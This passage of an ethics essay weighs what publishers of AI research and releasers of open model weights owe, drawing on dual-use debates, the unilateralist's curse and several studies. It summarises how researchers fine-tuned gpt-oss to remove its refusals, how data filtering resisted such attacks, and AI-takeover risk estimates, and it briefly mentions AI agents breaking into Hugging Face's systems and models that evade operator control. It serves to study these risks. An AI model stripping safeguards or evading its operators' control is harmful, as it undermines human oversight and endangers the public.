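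*Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) says that the ruling has largely ended such suits. Plaintiffs seldom won at trial, but the suits put some pressure on companies because many settled, sometimes for millions of dollars. A provider that knowingly helps a foreign government persecute its citizens now has less to fear from American courts than one that knowingly helps terrorists, because the terrorism law in the nightclub case still covers aiding and abetting. The difference comes from the statutes, not from how wrong the help is. Congress added aiding and abetting to the terrorism law in 2016, and it could do the same for torture.

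## What do publishers of AI research owe?

Unlike a cloud provider, a researcher who has published a training method can't cut off a dangerous user, and usually doesn't know who the users are. Any number of people can use the method at once, for decades, whereas a chip can be in only one data centre at a time.

In other ways, publishers are easier to defend than other suppliers. Knowledge has no effect until somebody applies it, and in the runaway case many people's free choices come between the researchers who published the methods and the failure of the payments network. A paper on how AI models break into networks might also help the hospital's security staff as much as the criminal group, whereas the servers that the group rents don't help the hospital.

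### Research with two uses

Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. *Dual-use decision making* traces the policy debate to 2001, when Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The strain killed every ordinary mouse, including vaccinated ones, and 60 per cent of mice with genetic resistance. The work might have helped control plagues of rodents, but someone might also have used it to make a deadlier human poxvirus. Later that year, somebody posted anthrax to American senators and media figures, infecting 22 people and killing five.

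Research is "dual-use" if people could use it to help or to harm. The philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid gave the standard account in 2007. In a passage quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, they say the researcher faces a dilemma because of "the potential actions of others". The mousepox team wanted to control mice, and its paper was a problem only because some reader might want to kill people. Regulators face the dilemma too, because they can step in. Selgelid has defended a moderate position on censoring such work.

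American scientists have generally preferred to govern themselves rather than give government agencies much control over what they publish, because they fear that control would delay useful discoveries. *The dual use of research ethics committees* argues that professional self-governance isn't enough to protect the public from biological threats. Miller and Selgelid describe "one and the same piece" of research with good and bad uses. That description suits a mousepox experiment but fits AI less well, because a model that can attack a hospital usually draws on hundreds of papers.

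John Forge, a philosopher of science, accepts that providing the means to harm is different from harming, but argues in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013) that it still needs a justification. He compares scientists to a railway guard. If someone falls out of an open carriage door, we blame the guard and not the other passengers, because checking the doors is his job. Forge thinks science affects people so deeply that looking ahead is part of every scientist's job, so scientists are responsible for what they should have foreseen as well as what they intended. He concedes that nobody could have expected Newton to predict every use of his theory of gravity. But scientists who apply for funding already list the useful things their work might lead to, and Forge sees no reason why they couldn't list the harmful ones.

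Under Forge's strict test for dual-use research, scientists should justify a project as if the harmful use were its main aim, then offer the good use as a reason for going ahead anyway. Only good uses that prevent harm count, because he thinks morality forbids us to harm people but merely encourages us to help them. If there is a risk of misuse, he would have scientists tell trusted colleagues instead of publishing.

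The main objection is that this test would rule out far too much. A method that halves the cost of training a model helps translators, students and small companies, but little of that help prevents harm, so Forge wouldn't let it outweigh even a small risk. The test would also rule out road maps, which occasionally help burglars but mostly save people time. Forge expects some researchers to dislike his caution. But his point about foresight doesn't depend on the strict test, so a researcher who rejects the test still has to look ahead.

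### Leaving the question to others

Some scientists think they may make decisions about their research without asking how others will use the results. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, said that when you see something "technically sweet", you do it first and argue about what to do with it later. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas 2014) calls roughly this attitude scientific isolationism.

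Thomas Douglas argues that a company selling cleaning products should consider whether people will use them to make illegal drugs, and he sees no obvious reason to treat knowledge differently. He then responds to the arguments for isolationism. Even if knowledge is valuable for its own sake, that value can't always come first, because then a society should pay for hospitals only when they helped science. Uncertainty about how people will use a discovery is no reason to ignore the question, since a government that arms rebels in a civil war must consider how they will use the weapons even though it can't be sure.

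A scientist may also say that holding back is pointless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Douglas answers with the case of two research groups that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 the groups and several other scientists agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Any one of them could have broken it, so each helped to delay the research by up to a year, which may be long enough to prepare new rules or defences.

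Douglas finds the argument from a division of moral labour more promising. A defence lawyer works for her client and leaves it to the court to reach a just verdict. Perhaps scientists should likewise pursue the truth while specialists decide which findings are too dangerous. That would save each scientist from duplicating the specialists' work, and the specialists would presumably judge better.

Douglas gives two replies. First, leaving misuse to specialists works only if the specialists exist and do their part. When he wrote, the committees that approve experiments mostly checked how researchers treated their human subjects, and weren't generally asked to consider misuse by readers. Second, even in an ideal system, it would be wise to have scientists make a quick check when there is a clear risk of severe misuse, since this would rarely be needed and would take little effort. Douglas concludes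 that scientists may ignore misuse in most cases, though not in the most important ones. But a scientist can't know which kind of case she has without looking, so she needs at least to glance at every project, even if that usually takes a minute.

### Work that seems too general to worry about

Many AI developers don't consider how their work might be used to cause harm. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Those furthest from any finished product tended to think of their work as a general tool whose uses were other people's responsibility. One academic had found a new way to optimise machine-learning models and was pleased that its applications were potentially endless. When the interviewer asked about worrying uses, he could think of none beyond the usual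 ways to abuse machine learning. Another person compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer uses for gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

People further down the chain often passed the problem on too. An engineer who built translation demos knew that translations could be biased, but thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Wong (2023), in *Thinking Upstream*, add that developers near the end of the chain felt unequipped to fix the flaws they had inherited. Douglas thinks the division of moral labour fails in this situation, because everyone relies on a person who isn't doing the job.

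Widder and Nafus conducted 27 interviews and recruited partly through their own contacts, so their study shows how the excuse works but not how common the attitude is. Part of the excuse is sound. The more general a method is, the less its author can predict about any particular misuse, and the less the method contributes to any one attack. Someone who publishes a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers is no more responsible when criminals attack a hospital than someone who improves the electricity supply.

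But a general method also has more users, so it is more likely that at least one will misuse it. The academic's technique may well have added no new kind of abuse, but as Widder and Nafus point out, it could make the existing kinds work better. He also can't celebrate endless applications while treating the bad ones as unrelated to his work. Several people in the study saw the connection easily once they stepped outside their jobs. One said that when friends asked whether his work on AI got people killed by drones, he couldn't deny it.

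Researchers would do better to ask what a method makes easier than how general it is. Suppose a team trains a model to keep working inside a computer network for days without instructions. The method is general, since companies could use it for maintenance, but its dangers are easy to list.

### When publication helps attackers more

After making the list, the researcher has to judge whether publication would do more for the people who cause those harms or for those who prevent them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what this depends on. For attackers, the researcher should ask whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another, and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding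 but not to make it themselves. A government's hackers might have found the method unaided, and a teenager may not understand the paper. The criminal group in the hospital case, with a few good programmers and no researchers, is in the zone.

For defenders, the questions are whether they already knew about the danger, how many people will now work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

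Software flaws do well on this test, because programmers can often write a repair within weeks and send it automatically to every affected computer. Security researchers therefore usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish it later. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher described how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because a blueprint for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone protect people from nuclear weapons.

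AI researchers have often borrowed their ideas about publication from software security. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, critics objected that defenders needed to study the technology and that malicious people could easily build their own. Two master's students made a copy to prove the second point. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with software security holds, because AI often exploits human habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Software that detects fakes may help, but it might have to listen to everyone's calls, and attackers can train their fakes to get past it. The defenders are often large technology companies, which could probably have made the discovery without the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively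 conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, so a paper could be bad for security and still worth publishing. They also advise researchers to judge the whole line of work a paper belongs to. For example, critics said GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be much use for propaganda, but other researchers soon made such text easier to steer.

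The hospital case fits their argument less well than the faked voice, because the criminals exploit flaws in software, which programmers can repair. Anderljung and Hazell note that defenders can also use AI to find those flaws, and might eventually become invulnerable if it is possible to write code without any. But hospitals run old equipment and are slow to update it, so a paper on automated break-ins could help criminals for years before it helped hospitals. The Goldilocks zone has probably also changed since 2020. People who lack the skill to turn a paper into a working program can now ask an AI model to do it, so leaving the code out of a paper protects less than it did.

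Shevlane and Dafoe offer a different remedy for the runaway case. If the danger comes from a defect in the method, such as a tendency to produce models that slip out of control, researchers can delay publication until they have fixed it. This would help every careful user and even some careless ones. Researchers have no such defect to fix when a criminal wants the method because it works as intended.

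### The most optimistic researcher decides

Estimates of these risks will differ, and one researcher's mistake can be enough to cause harm. Douglas gives an example in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book. A scientist could find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. There is a 50 per cent chance that the finding leads to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance that it leads to an attack that kills 100,000. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500 lives, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000, so the project has an expected net loss of 2,500 lives. If the chance of an attack were below 2.5 per cent, the expected benefit would exceed the expected loss, but nobody can measure such a chance precisely.

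Now suppose five laboratories have all made the discovery. They agree about the vaccine, but each has to estimate for itself the chance of an attack if anyone publishes. The true chance is 5 per cent.

| Laboratory | Estimated chance of an attack | Expected lives saved minus lives lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | −5,500 | Hold back |
| B | 6% | −3,500 | Hold back |
| C | 5% | −2,500 | Hold back |
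| D | 4% | −1,500 | Hold back |
| E | 2% | +500 | Publish |

The average estimate is exactly right and four of the five laboratories hold back, but the recipe becomes public because E publishes it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It resembles an auction for an oil field, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the oil. E has made an ordinary error, not a selfish or careless one, and the other laboratories cannot make up for it by holding back.

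The risk that some laboratory will wrongly publish grows with the number of laboratories. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent with five laboratories, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. If five laboratories agreed to publish only when at least three of them were in favour, the chance of wrongful publication would fall below 1 per cent. These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Researchers read the same papers and talk to the same people, so they will often make the same mistakes, and voting would help less.

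Bostrom and his colleagues recommend what they call a principle of conformity. People in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, for instance by discussing the decision with the others, following the majority, or considering what it suggests if no one else wants to go ahead. E should ask itself what A, B, C and D have noticed that it hasn't. If E has evidence that the others lack, it should share it with them before making it public.

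One objection is that this principle could protect a self-interested majority. If four companies want to hide a danger in their products and a fifth wants to reveal it, the fifth shouldn't give way just because it is outnumbered. But the principle is meant for people who share a goal and disagree about the facts, not for companies protecting their sales. The curse can also work in reverse. If any one of five reviewers can block a paper, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and useful work may never appear. Bostrom and his colleagues apply their principle to such vetoes too.

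Physicists faced this problem before the Second World War, when Leo Szilard urged his colleagues not to publish nuclear data that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie published some anyway. According to Forge, the data were wrong and German scientists don't seem to have taken an interest, but he still calls the decision irresponsible.

Laboratory D might reason that E will publish anyway, so D may as well publish first. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore such predictions when deciding and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice while the knowledge is still secret. Once E has published, D's silence protects nobody, and D may do more good by publishing what it knows about defences.

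### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

Leading AI laboratories publish much less about their methods than they once did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and had held back some papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release findings that competitors could use or that made its Gemini models look bad.

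A laboratory may delay publishing a method to prevent misuse or to protect its profits. The two motives are easy to confuse, because a method that helps a rival company may also help a criminal or a careless developer. But a laboratory worried about misuse has a reason to tell people who can do something about it, such as government testers, the makers of vulnerable software and even its competitors' security staff. A laboratory protecting its profits would tell its competitors last. A six-month delay gives a company a head start, but it serves safety only if someone uses the time to prepare a defence.

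Commercial secrecy isn't wrong in itself, since nobody owes competitors their best ideas, and it can keep a dangerous method from people who would misuse it, whatever the motive. But it is unreliable protection, because it ends as soon as publishing becomes more profitable, and it does little when others can rediscover the method. OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1, the reasoning model it announced in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek openly described a method that, it said, produced a model of similar ability. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking what a laboratory is doing, and Shevlane and Dafoe count such checking among the benefits of openness.

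Most papers pose little danger, so researchers owe them only a brief check for possible harm. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that too much precaution can leave researchers ruled by fear, and recommends stronger oversight where the risks are greater. If a researcher can see a clear route from a paper to severe harm, she should get an opinion from someone with no stake in publishing it, warn the people who would have to defend against it, and find out whether other teams have the same result. She can also publish the finding without the steps needed to repeat it. She shouldn't have to do all this alone, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest that journals and conferences review papers for possible misuse, and that governments consider secrecy orders on patents in extreme cases. They admit that restricting ideas is a blunt method.

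Publishers sometimes have a duty to release a paper they would rather withhold. If a laboratory discovers that its training method tends to produce models that evade their operators' control, it can publish a warning without describing the method. The company in the runaway case might have ignored such a warning, but its chip maker, its insurers and the payments network could have acted on it. One former DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had blocked research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. A person close to DeepMind said it didn't block papers about security flaws. If the researcher was right, DeepMind withheld the kind of finding that users and regulators most needed to see, and concern about misuse would not explain that.

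## What do those who release model weights owe?

A developer that releases model weights gives people a trained model, whereas a researcher who publishes a training method leaves readers to find the chips, data and engineers they need to use it. The criminals in the hospital case can download the model and use it without understanding how it was trained or paying any of the cost of training it.

A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up its power to stop misuse. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes this loss in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer of a closed model can look for misuse, repair its safeguards when somebody finds a way round them, choose who has access, and withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this for copies that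 other people run.

A cloud provider's clearest duty is to stop serving a customer once it knows that the customer is doing harm. A developer that has released its weights can never do this, because of its own decision to release them. Its inability is a poor excuse, like that of a landlord who gives every applicant a permanent key and truthfully says, after a burglary, that he had no way to keep the burglar out. A developer that releases weights therefore has to take most of its precautions before the upload, whereas a cloud provider can keep taking them for years.

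### Taking down one's own fence

Suppose a developer offers a model through its own website for six months, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts, and then publishes the weights. On McMahan's rule, the developer only allows the harm that follows, just as it would if it stopped monitoring accounts. This is because the barriers are its own and need upkeep, even though they are already working. The verdict is the same if the developer never ran a closed service, because people may also withdraw a barrier of their own that isn't working yet. The developer would then resemble the doctor who moves a respirator from one patient to five others.

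But the respirator protects the patient from a disease the doctor did not cause, while the filters protect the public from the developer's own product. Imagine a man who keeps a tiger behind a fence that he built and repairs every day. If he takes the fence down and the tiger mauls a neighbour, all of McMahan's factors suggest that he merely allowed the mauling, which is absurd. McMahan could reply that the man supplied the tiger as well as the fence, so he is responsible for more than removing a barrier. That is a good reply, but it applies equally to the developer, which supplied the model as well as the filters.

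The refusals that a developer trains into the weights raise a different problem, because the developer leaves them in place but gives other people the power to remove them. When the criminals remove them, they take away a barrier that somebody else provided and that was working by itself, so on McMahan's rule they do harm. But the developer knew that someone would remove them. Woollard's appeal to ownership doesn't settle the matter either. The safeguards are the developer's own, which suggests that withdrawing them allows harm rather than does it, but the upload is also a positive fact in the chain that leads to the hospital.

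Releasing model weights is better treated as supplying a means, and therefore as enabling harm, whatever the right view of the safeguards. The strength of the developer's duty then depends on what the model can do, what people could already do without it, and what everyone else would lose if the developer withheld it.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Developers often check how many dangerous requests a model refuses, but this is a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk, because a determined user can train the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make gpt-oss.

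They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars for compute, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They altered copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop them refusing requests, and gave them extra training in either biology or hacking. The copies complied with almost everything and were about as capable as before. The team compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

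The biology tests covered skills such as spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the others. On four more tests, which the team ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below what it calls High capability, the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological weapons. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training.

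The hacking copy trained on 264 practice puzzles and hardly improved. It remained behind o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. It mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising ideas. The team estimated that the model could solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on his own computer, but so many failures would probably give him away on somebody else's network.

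OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model didn't reach High capability in either field, which answered one of the main questions about the release.

Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss seriously, but they didn't give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do. They may also have understated gpt-oss's abilities, because their practice material included no undiscovered flaws in real software and their tools were simple. They warn developers not to judge a release by its marginal risk alone, because small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

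OpenAI also assessed its own model, and Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that no outsider oversaw the decision to release it. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI did more than these competitors, but a developer's goodwill shouldn't determine how much it checks before an irreversible release.

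### Leaving the knowledge out

People can train refusals away because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the model by filtering its training data. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the team deleted all the flagged documents, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training data. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of them and kept the harmless ones. This review used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training.

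The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and no worse on general knowledge. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps, whereas most earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred.

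O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run 10,000 rounds can probably run more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material, since the collection they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user gave them, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied information. The models were small and weak by current standards, and the tests used simple questions about related but fairly harmless facts.

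Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as one trained without the cut. A developer that says it filtered its data should say how much it removed and show what difference this made.

Filtering would also give the hospital less protection than the victims of a biological attack. It works best when the dangerous facts come from a small fraction of the training documents. The skills that help someone break into a network overlap heavily with ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers want from a model. So a developer can reduce the biological danger without making the model much less useful, and would need a good reason not to, but it has no similarly easy way to produce a model that writes good software and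 can't help a hacker.

### The gap between open and closed models

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict who uses it, which gives defenders such as hospitals and software companies time to start repairing their systems. That time runs out when somebody releases an open-weight model with the same ability. Several organisations have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

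| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
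| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and its 2026 general figure comes from an index that combines many tests. Both figures from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, come from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time.

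AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, and it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it ten times on a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so a real hospital might be harder to break into. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

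These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI saw the gap in hacking narrow by mid-2026, but in October Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next leading model. Closed models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking in April, and open models may not have caught up with those yet. Public tests may also overstate some models' abilities. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no developer could have trained on. A reasonable estimate is that defenders get about half a year before open models catch up.

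That isn't much time for a hospital with old equipment. It is also shorter than it looks, because open models can be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over a dollar with a weaker DeepSeek model.

The existing evidence also shows that models have become much better at cyberattacks since OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In 2025 no model in that study could finish a simulated attack without help. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's programmers had published the fixes in their code but hadn't yet sent them to users. This weakens the usual advantage of software, that it can be repaired quickly, because a model that can work out a flaw from its repair gives attackers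 a chance to strike before users receive the repair.

These were researchers' experiments, and actual misuse is less well documented. The worst documented misuse is the making of child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, reported in 2023 that offenders were making them with freely available models on their own computers, where no company could see what they were doing. For language models, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no widespread catastrophic misuse up to July 2025, but they point out that waiting for proof would mean waiting for the disaster. The absence is also weak evidence of safety because a company can search its records for criminals who use its closed model, but nobody holds records for a model that runs on a private machine. In the attack on the British schools,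 for example, the model's origin remains unknown.

### What people gain from open weights

AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own servers without sending patient records to an AI company. Users can adapt the model to a special task and pay only for the computing. They can also count on keeping it, because no provider can change it or take it away. This permanence is valuable to a clinic that builds its work around a model, but it also makes misuse impossible to stop.

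Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including part of AISI's research into how models work internally. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study how missing knowledge shows up inside a network. Open weights also let outsiders test a model without its maker's cooperation. CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to download GLM-5.2, run it on its own machines, and report that the model never refused to help develop software attacks in ten tasks.

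Economists have less to say about the size of the benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and a forecast that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run, but they acknowledge that neither figure measures open-weight AI. The better evidence is that many people choose these models. The code-sharing site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open projects using generative AI in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

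Supporters also say that open weights prevent a handful of companies from controlling the technology. This has some merit, because a government or small business that can run its own model doesn't depend on a foreign company's terms. But a release gives this power to everyone, and some people would use it to oppress others. A regime that could never have built a strong model, for example, can adapt one for that purpose.

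People also disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face has expert engineers who could start using a new model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

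### Counting deaths on both sides

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to estimate what would happen if developers released open-weight models that could definitely give people with a basic technical education significant help in making biological weapons. It was written soon after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would do so.

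The author guesses that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year than a world where no one releases them and the closed ones have good safeguards. Most of these are expected deaths from a small chance of a catastrophe. The author puts the number killed by COVID-19 at about 30 million, and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or some much deadlier outbreaks. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the yearly loss would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights would be as large.

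The post nevertheless concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm, because the author worries far more about future AI systems seizing control. Open weights let researchers outside the companies work on preventing this, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and the expected deaths from takeover and related causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity.

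On those figures, the conclusion depends on a very small effect. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is an expected loss of 1.6 billion lives, and open weights would have to reduce it by one part in 16,000 to save 100,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether it is a reduction. One reader replied that open weights give countries such as North Korea AI nearly as capable as the leading models, and that a wave of biological attacks might make governments worse at handling AI. If these effects increased the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, the releases would cause twice as many deaths as the author estimated and save no lives.

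Readers also disputed the other figures. One thought the 0.1 per cent was too low, while another pointed out that terrorists have rarely tried to kill as many people as they could, even when cheap methods were available. A third said that safety researchers mostly worked with small open models and had hardly used the largest ones. If so, developers could release small models and keep most of the research benefit with much less risk. The author conceded that this was quite uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

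The author doesn't campaign for such releases, and describes them as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. The author thinks a company that released the weights anyway would be acting aggressively and unilaterally, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. This is the most persuasive part of the post, because people who would die in a pandemic haven't agreed to the risk, and a company that gains customers from a release is a poor judge of whether to make it.

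The author would oppose release, or at least think it bad, once models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. The author also recommends cheaper protections, such as removing virology from the training data and requiring DNA manufacturers to check their orders and customers. Open weights would be much less valuable, the author adds, if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. A company that defends its releases as a help to safety research should therefore explain why it can't offer that access instead.

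### Open by default, or by degrees

Many developers and businesses think that companies should release weights unless there is strong evidence of harm. They can point out that the benefits are already real, while the worst dangers are still forecasts. Withholding a useful model to hinder a few criminals is also a serious loss to millions of people. But a developer that wrongly delays a release can correct the mistake next month, while released weights can't be recalled. It also takes only one mistaken developer to make a dangerous model available, as with dangerous research. These are good reasons to test first and to wait when the results are unclear, but not to hold back a model that has passed.

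Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with stricter conditions for stronger models. They complain that the industry has no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Under a tiered system, a university might publish a small translation model after a simple check. A company with the strongest open model might first have to let outsiders attempt what OpenAI did to gpt-oss. It could also run the model as a closed service for several months, watch how people misuse it, and warn those who would have to defend against it.

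For the most dangerous models, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest giving the weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases. This is the weakest tier, because one dishonest or careless user can turn it into a public release. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Researchers could instead work on a dangerous model while it stays on the developer's own machines, which would be less convenient but would let the developer end their access.

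Someone also has to set the limits for each tier, and tests of dangerous abilities are noisy. Large companies might welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to meet. These are reasons to keep the requirements for weak models very light. The evidence also supports this, since criminals gain little from a model worse than those they already have. The developer whose model is about to become the strongest open one has the heaviest duty, because its release ends defenders' time to prepare.

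Others prefer to divide responsibility according to who controls each choice. The table applies this idea to an open-weight model.

| Who | What they control | What they answer for on this view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Training data, tests, and whether and when to release | Careless testing, and abilities it should have found |
| The hosting site | Which files it lists and who may download them | Continuing to offer a model it knows is built for harm |
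| Whoever alters the model | What the altered version will do, and who else gets it | Removing safeguards and sharing the result |
| Whoever runs it | What they use it for, and which filters they add | The attack itself, or a careless use |

This is a fair way to divide blame, and it doesn't hold a developer responsible for everything that strangers do. It also fits cases where users are careless. Özcan and colleagues note that people who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests may not reveal this. A company that adapts a model for its customers should test it again, whatever the original developer did.

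The view goes wrong if it lets developers ignore that they chose to give up control by uploading the weights. That choice also determined whether the other people in the table would have any decisions to make, and developers are responsible for it even though they can't control what happens next. So the division of responsibility is a good account of what people owe after a release, but it works only alongside some standard, such as the tiers, for deciding whether to release at all.

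### What a licence can do

A developer may try to keep some control over how people use a model by attaching a licence. Traditional open-source licences mostly deal with copying and sharing software and don't forbid particular uses. Some AI developers' licences ban uses such as weapons development, but Epoch AI classes several leading open models, including gpt-oss, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, as having no such restrictions.

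Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, but researchers in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway, which Özcan and colleagues take as proof that licences are hard to enforce. A developer can't sue someone it can't identify, and a contract won't deter a criminal group planning to attack a hospital. But licences influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation. A licence may stop a legitimate business from selling a surveillance tool built on the model, and it gives the developer grounds to complain if one does.

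A licence's ban on harmful uses is worth including, but it isn't a safeguard against people who intend harm. It shows that the developer doesn't intend the harm, but not that the developer took care, because a developer can't rely on a rule it expects people to ignore.

### What hosting sites owe

Most people get open models from a hosting site. NVIDIA says that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share more than 3 million models. The site is also a supplier. It can't recall downloaded copies, but it keeps offering each file until removing it, so it resembles a cloud provider more than a developer.

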